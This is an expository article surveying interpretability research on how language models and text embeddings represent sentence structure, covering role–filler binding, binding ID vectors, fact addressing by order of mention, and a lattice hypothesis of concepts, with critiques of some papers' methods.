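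McCoy and colleagues examined the activation at the full stop in seven language models. This activation often contains enough information to reconstruct the whole sentence. Surprisingly, for sentences with varied grammar, roles based on position fitted it much better than grammatical roles. A separate decoder, trained on real activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, reconstructed 71% of these sentences word for word. It reconstructed 96% when given vectors calculated from the words and their positions. The researchers infer that the model has an imperfect version of the role–filler structure. But the calculated vectors may also be easier to decode because they leave out whatever else the real activations contain.

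### Who did what in a text embedding

Text embeddings also seem to have this structure, at least for very simple sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Role–filler equations explained more than 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models, including Qwen3 Embedding, and more than 60% in those of three language models.

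Unbinding a role from a vector is a linear operation, so it can serve as a linear probe. Zhang and McCoy calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from a single equation per model, and these largely matched the accuracy of conventionally trained probes. The subject and object probes shared the same word vectors and differed only in the role they unbound. The embedding models therefore encode much of the information about who did what in a regular form, even though a single cosine between two sentences doesn't reveal it. But with only one sentence pattern, the subject probe could just as well be detecting the second word.

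### Tags and order of mention

A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it doesn't have to pack a whole sentence into one. In a text about "a green square and a blue circle", it could give "green" and "square" one tag and "blue" and "circle" another. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found evidence of such tags, called binding ID vectors, in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Changing these vectors changed which attribute the model linked to which object. The farther apart two of the vectors are, the better the model distinguishes them.

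In the simplest version, the model adds the tag to the word:

green + b₁, square + b₁, blue + b₂, circle + b₂

This works only while the four vectors stay separate. Their sum would be the same if the square were blue and the circle green, so storing a whole sentence in one vector requires something like multiplication.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that a small subspace of the activations records the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing the activations in this subspace affects which attributes the model binds to which entities.

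Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how a question finds the right fact. Suppose a prompt says "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asks what Bob eats. The model could look for the fact about Bob or for fact number two. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged this change over many prompts with different names and foods. If models address facts by number, the activation should be roughly

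activation = part for this context + address of fact 1, 2, 3 …

and the average change should be the step from address 1 to address 2. Adding that step to a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer with the second fact of the new list.

Zhou tried all such steps on lists of four facts:

| Model | Answered with the intended fact | Same, using the model's own activation for that question |
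|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

Random changes of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01% of cases. Another test separated the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, activations for questions about people like Carol were closer to the typical activation for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

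Order of mention also took time to learn. After 5 billion training tokens, activations in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, seemed to depend on the person named. By 42 billion, they seemed to depend on the order of the facts too.

This is strong evidence for Qwen and weaker evidence for the others. Fact numbers explained 66% of the variance between questions in Qwen but only 29% in Gemma. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the steps worked 44.5% of the time in Qwen and 14% in Llama. The addresses apply only to a range of middle and late layers. Earlier layers represent the name in the question, and the final layers represent the answer. In longer lists, the addresses of later facts are closer together and harder to reach. Zhou cites other work in which models then rely more on the words themselves.

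An address doesn't specify who did what within a fact. Zhou found that for facts like "Alice loves Bob", activations depended on both the fact's number and which of its two people was the answer to the question. This is close to Smolensky's idea of a role.

### "And" and "or" from thresholds

Structure can also relate concepts to one another. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept can be read along a direction in the vector space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute, such as "has feathers", a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The paper defines a concept as a set of attributes, which corresponds to the region of the vector space where all of them hold.

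Logical operations then become operations on lists of attributes. "A and B" requires every attribute of both concepts. "A or B" requires only the attributes they share, which gives the narrowest concept that covers both. For example, "sparrow or robin" might become "songbird". The concepts form a lattice, which means any two have a narrowest common generalisation and a broadest common specialisation.

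Xiong had GPT-4o list attributes for five groups of WordNet nouns and label which nouns have them. Directions fitted to the activations of three language models recovered these labels with F1 scores of 78% to 83% for animals, plants and food, and 70% to 75% for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45% to 50%. Xiong then used the attributes to predict which concepts include which, with scores of 57% to 77%, compared with 33% to 51% for random directions.

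The paper also proves that such attributes form a lattice, but this isn't evidence about language models. Once the thresholds are fixed, the result holds for any table of yes-or-no labels, including a random one.

The tests of "and" and "or" have a more serious problem. Suppose the attributes are "flies" and "lives in water", and two concepts have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Something that belongs to both concepts flies and lives in water, so its values are (1, 1), the higher of each pair. But Xiong's formula for "and" takes the lower values, which gives (0, 0), and the formula for "or" takes the higher, the reverse of what the definitions imply. The formulas still ranked the right concepts higher than the baselines did, but the top results for "dog and wolf" include "terrier" and "beagle", which aren't wolves, and those for "dog or wolf" include "pet", which needn't be either. The experiments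 are much stronger evidence for readable attributes and some hierarchy than for logic.

### What a known rule leaves unexplained

Someone who knows the combination rule and the role vectors can recover specific information from a sentence's vector, such as who acted. But the result is another vector, which may be no easier to interpret than the original embeddings. Unbinding "agent" returns the vector for "dog" but doesn't reveal what the model represents about dogs.

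The rule alone doesn't determine the parts because, as with singular value decomposition, different sets of parts can add up to the same matrix. The matrix for "dog bites man" could equally be the sum of two mixtures of dog and man, each filling a mixture of agent and patient. McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the fillers and roles themselves and fitting many sentences at once. A network that learned its own roles could follow the rule perfectly and still have roles that no person would recognise.

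Learned parts can sometimes be interpreted. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines vectors for the squares of a game board and finds higher cosine similarity between the vectors of squares that are close together on the same row, column or diagonal. Researchers can recognise this pattern because they already know what the board looks like.

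### Hybrids with language models

Some developers have built role–filler binding into transformers. In 2019, Imanol Schlag and colleagues gave each attention head a role vector, which the model multiplies, coordinate by coordinate, with what the head retrieves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* cites improvements in mathematics and text summarisation from such designs. The roles come from training and have no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

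GPT-OSS with calculated activations is another kind of hybrid. An equation with labelled parts represents the input, and the language model writes the answer. The equation is easier to read because people supplied the labels. So far the hybrid covers only six narrow tasks, and the experiments on them took just over 3,000 hours of GPU time.
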